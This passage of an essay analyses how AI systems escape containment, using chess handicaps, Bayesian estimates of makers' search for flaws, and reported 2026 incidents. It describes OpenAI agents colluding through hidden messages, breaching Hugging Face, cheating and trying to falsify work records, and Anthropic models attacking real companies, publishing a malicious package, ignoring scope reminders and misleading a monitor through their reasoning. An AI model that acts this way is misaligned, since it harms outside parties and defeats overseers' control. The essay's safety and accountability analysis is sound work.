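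So the chess reply refutes the third step of the dilemma as a general rule, since we can have good evidence that something will happen without knowing how. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would get past any particular boundary, because no superintelligence has a track record and its makers can start it at a large disadvantage. Rudnick's premise that only an equal or greater intelligence could limit a superintelligence amounts to assuming that no disadvantage is ever large enough.

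But chess also gives makers a reason to choose the handicap carefully. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that a person needs to be close to an international master, usually a player rated about 2,400, to break even in fast games against the version that starts without its queen. By a simple estimate, that version should be much weaker. If an engine is rated 3,500 and a pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, losing a queen, worth nine or ten pawns, should reduce it to about 1,500 to 1,700, and any grandmaster should win easily. Part of the gap is due to the speed of the games. The rest suggests that a handicap large enough for one system may be too small for another that has trained to play with it.

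### When the makers can't find a way out

Makers who examine their own boundary and find no route past it may conclude that there is none. Cryptographers have long warned against this, because anyone can design a cipher that they can't break themselves. The experts who reviewed HAWK, for example, missed the weakness that Claude later found. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about gatekeepers. He writes that if people can't think of an argument that would persuade them, this just means that their brains have searched for one and not yet found it.

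"Just" is slightly too strong, since a failed search is some evidence. How much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the makers think there is a 50% chance that their boundary has an opening. If their search would find an existing opening 80% of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the search would find an existing opening only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives about 47%, so the makers have learned mainly that they are out of ideas, and almost nothing about the boundary.

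Makers usually don't know how good they are at finding openings, but they can measure it. One person can secretly add 20 openings to a copy of the boundary, and the others can try to find them. If they find only four, their failure to find any in the original is weak evidence that it has none. If they find all 20, they are good at finding the sort of opening a colleague would think of, but a more capable system might use a different sort.

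## Who made the opening in the escapes recorded in 2026

During 2026 AI models got past several boundaries through openings that their makers had missed. People then argued over whether to blame the models or the makers, but four separate questions are involved:

1. Who left the opening?
2. Who worked out the route?
3. Did anyone ask for it?
4. Who answers for it, meaning who has to explain the result, put it right and pay for the damage?

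Suppose a tenant loses her keys and asks a locksmith to get her into her flat, and he climbs in through a window the landlord left unlatched. The landlord left the opening, the locksmith worked out the route, and the tenant asked him to get in. If he then reads her letters, he is doing something nobody asked for, even though he came in through the same window.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

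In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do. It gave them no direct internet access, and they could install software only through an intermediary program that an outside vendor had written and OpenAI ran. OpenAI also meant to prevent contact between agents working on different tasks.

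OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that program and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

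OpenAI first said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. On 26 August it gave a fuller explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), saying that the agents were trying to cheat and rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among them.

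The agents could confer because they had found a way to leave each other messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They therefore went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

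Several people contributed to the opening without knowing it. The vendor wrote a program with a flaw, and OpenAI made that program part of the boundary and let it connect to the internet. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and thought it was sound. It had not run its monitors on its tests of the agents, and it now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had also seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

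The agents worked out the route. OpenAI had asked them to break into the test software, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. At least one agent reasoned that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution."

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and disclosed a fourth on 9 September. All four took place in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed.

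- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took data from the company in four separate runs. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, which removed it within about an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it, and the model had used information from one of them to get into a security company's database.
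- An internal research model broke into another company's application, and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

These were escapes in the sense used here, because Anthropic had meant to rule out any effect on outside systems.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It withdrew that judgement in September, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the configuration. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

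### The email to a researcher

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing dated 7 April 2026, describes a test in which a simulated user instructed an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message a researcher at Anthropic. The researcher was eating a sandwich in a park when the model's email arrived unexpectedly.

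The system was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model gained broad internet access and sent the email, as requested. It then posted details of what it had done on several hard-to-find but public websites. Nobody had asked it to do that, and Anthropic called it concerning.

The request makes it doubtful whether the email was an escape, since the testers had invited the model to cross that boundary. The public posts are a clearer case of escape, because the testers had invited only a message to one person. Anthropic adds that the model did not fully escape containment. The model got out of a computer separate from the one that ran it, and it showed no ability to reach its own weights.

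| Case | Who left the opening? | Who worked out the route? | Did anyone ask for it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The vendor and OpenAI, unknowingly | Hundreds of agents together | No, only for attacks on test software | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents, disclosed July to September 2026 | Anthropic and Irregular, by mistake | The models, though the way to the internet was already open | No, only for attacks on fictional targets | Anthropic, with Irregular |
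| Mythos Preview's email, spring 2026 | Whoever set up the test computer | The model | Yes | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview's public posts | The same people | The model | No | Anthropic |

### Was it only misconfiguration?

Some commentators think these cases show little about what machines can do. In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) attributes the recent breakouts to flawed evaluations, not rogue models. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar sees the Hugging Face attack as mainly a failure of containment and argues that the security principles of the past thirty years still determine the outcome. LeCun makes a similar complaint about leaky sandboxes.

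Anthropic's models got out through a connection that was already open, so they "had no need to 'hack out' of anything", as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) puts it. Once outside, the three models in the July report used basic techniques. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Misconfiguration is a much weaker explanation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents found and combined flaws that neither the vendor nor OpenAI had known about, which took considerable skill. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had disclosed earlier the same week that the unreleased model involved had also escaped from sandboxes in other tests.

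Others accept that people left the openings but say the models still decided to use them. One reply is that Anthropic had told its models that everything around them was simulated. We would not call someone a burglar if a company hired him to break into a mock office but gave him the address of a real one. So it matters a lot whether the models made an honest mistake. Anthropic investigated this most closely for Mythos 5, in three experiments.

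In the first, researchers took the evidence the model had seen during the incident and showed it to other copies, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

Next they reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these reruns, the model acknowledged that the target might be real, compared with about 11% before. It still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as without the added signs.

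Finally, they inserted a line stating explicitly that the system the model was dealing with was live on the public internet. The model never continued by its original route after that, but in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The second experiment is hard to explain as an honest mistake. If the model went ahead only because it thought the target was fake, making it doubt this should have held it back. But the third experiment shows that its beliefs did matter. It seems to have continued unless it was certain the target was real.

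The models had also been working for 10 to 34 hours, which may have made them harder to stop. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once 90% of the time. If it took three more turns after the reminder, the rate fell to 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is good evidence that the models were not plotting to get free. But Anthropic has studied the January incident less closely than the others, and METR has yet to investigate all four. Also, when researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, it said yes 27% of the time if they described its answer as a private note, and 13% otherwise.

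The model's written reasoning could also mislead an overseer even if the model was not trying to hide anything. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work so that the scoring program would not catch them cheating. Over 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small trials of this. But the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

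Comparing models helps separate the two causes. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in it about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same opening, so the difference must come from the models. Without an opening, though, none of them could have done any harm outside.

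Suppose that one test in a hundred has a connection that somebody left open by mistake. A model that misuses such connections 80% of the time will cause eight incidents in a thousand tests, and one that misuses them 30% of the time will cause three. If the makers instead keep the first model and halve the number of open connections, they will have four incidents. These rates come from a single artificial exercise and can't be used as forecasts, but they show that makers can reduce the risk by changing either the model's behavior or the number of open connections, so arguing over which is the "real" cause is unproductive.

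One of Anthropic's mistakes doesn't fit neatly under either cause. The company had told its models that they did not have internet access, which was false. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, an instruction that still applies when somebody leaves a connection open.

### What each answer is evidence for

Knowing who left the opening helps in judging the quality of the boundary. Anthropic's incidents show that the company was relying largely on one layer of defence and had not checked that it was in place. A much weaker model with the same tools could have revealed the same fault. It would be a mistake to generalise from these incidents to well-built boundaries. When outside testers put Mythos Preview in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, it found no new way out.

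If an AI system finds its own escape route, it has at least the ability that route required, which is little if someone had left an opening. The Hugging Face attack required much more, but hundreds of agents carried it out together, using a great deal of computing power. METR found that they achieved things none of them could have achieved alone. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore underestimate what they can do together.

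The main evidence about a model's disposition to escape is whether anyone asked it to. Mythos Preview's email shows that it could get out, but reveals almost nothing about whether it would have tried without the instruction. Its public posts are more informative, because nobody asked for them. Hacking tests are harder to interpret, because developers ask the model to be persistent and inventive in attacking some targets and hope it will leave everything else alone.

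A model's tendencies also depend on its circumstances. OpenAI found that giving its model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. Even within the attack, agents behaved differently. Some read the messages, decided that the project was unethical and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

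None of this is evidence that a system has gone rogue in the strongest sense. *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's did, and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. News reports used the word "rogue" freely, as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

### Why the makers still answer for it

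The first three answers help to explain an escape but don't settle who is responsible for it. A company might be tempted to argue that it can't be responsible for a route it never thought of. Trent (2026) explains in *Don't Blame the Bot* that programmers used to give software both a goal and a method, whereas people who use agents give them a goal and often leave the method open.

Leaving the method open is itself a choice, and people make it because they want the system to find methods for them. OpenAI ran its test to see what its models could discover. It can hardly be excused because they discovered something. The argument for holding makers responsible goes roughly like this:

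1. People answer for harm if they could have foreseen that kind of harm and could have taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
2. They can foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the steps that lead to it.
3. The makers knew that their models were good at breaking into systems, and had told them to do so with reduced safeguards.
4. They could have checked the boundary more carefully and watched what the models did.
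5. So the makers answer for the harm, whoever worked out the steps.

People already apply the second premise to other dangerous things. In English law, for instance, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the injuries it causes, even if nobody knew how it would get out of its cage. The fourth premise is especially strong for containment, because a claim that a system can't get out depends on conditions that often only the makers can check.

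Even if Samuel was wrong that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer, and the models really did decide to attack, their makers still chose where to put them and what to ask of them, and shaped how they decide. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The company released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable. It is now reasonably confident that leaving out this training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

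The best objection concerns harm that nobody could have foreseen. If the flaw in the vendor's program had been the only cause, OpenAI would deserve less blame, since even careful people miss things. But somebody would still have to repair the damage, and Trent points out that an agent can't bear the cost of a mistake or explain itself to a regulator. That alone doesn't prove that the makers should pay, but they are better candidates than the victims because they chose to run the test and expected to benefit from it. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* likewise argues that autonomy gives nobody immunity from legal accountability.

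Several parties can also share responsibility, and their shares need not match who left the opening. The vendor wrote the flawed program but did not choose to use it to confine models that were practising break-ins. Irregular built the exercises in which Anthropic's models got out, and Anthropic decided to run its models in them without their usual safeguards. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though this is not an admission of legal liability.

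Anthropic made that promise in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", an engineering custom of investigating failures without punishing individuals, so that people will report them. A company that expects to be punished for what it discloses has a reason not to look. METR knew that its own investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. One sensible compromise is to make companies pay for the harm whether or not they report it, and to penalise them further if they hide it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed that anyone had broken in.
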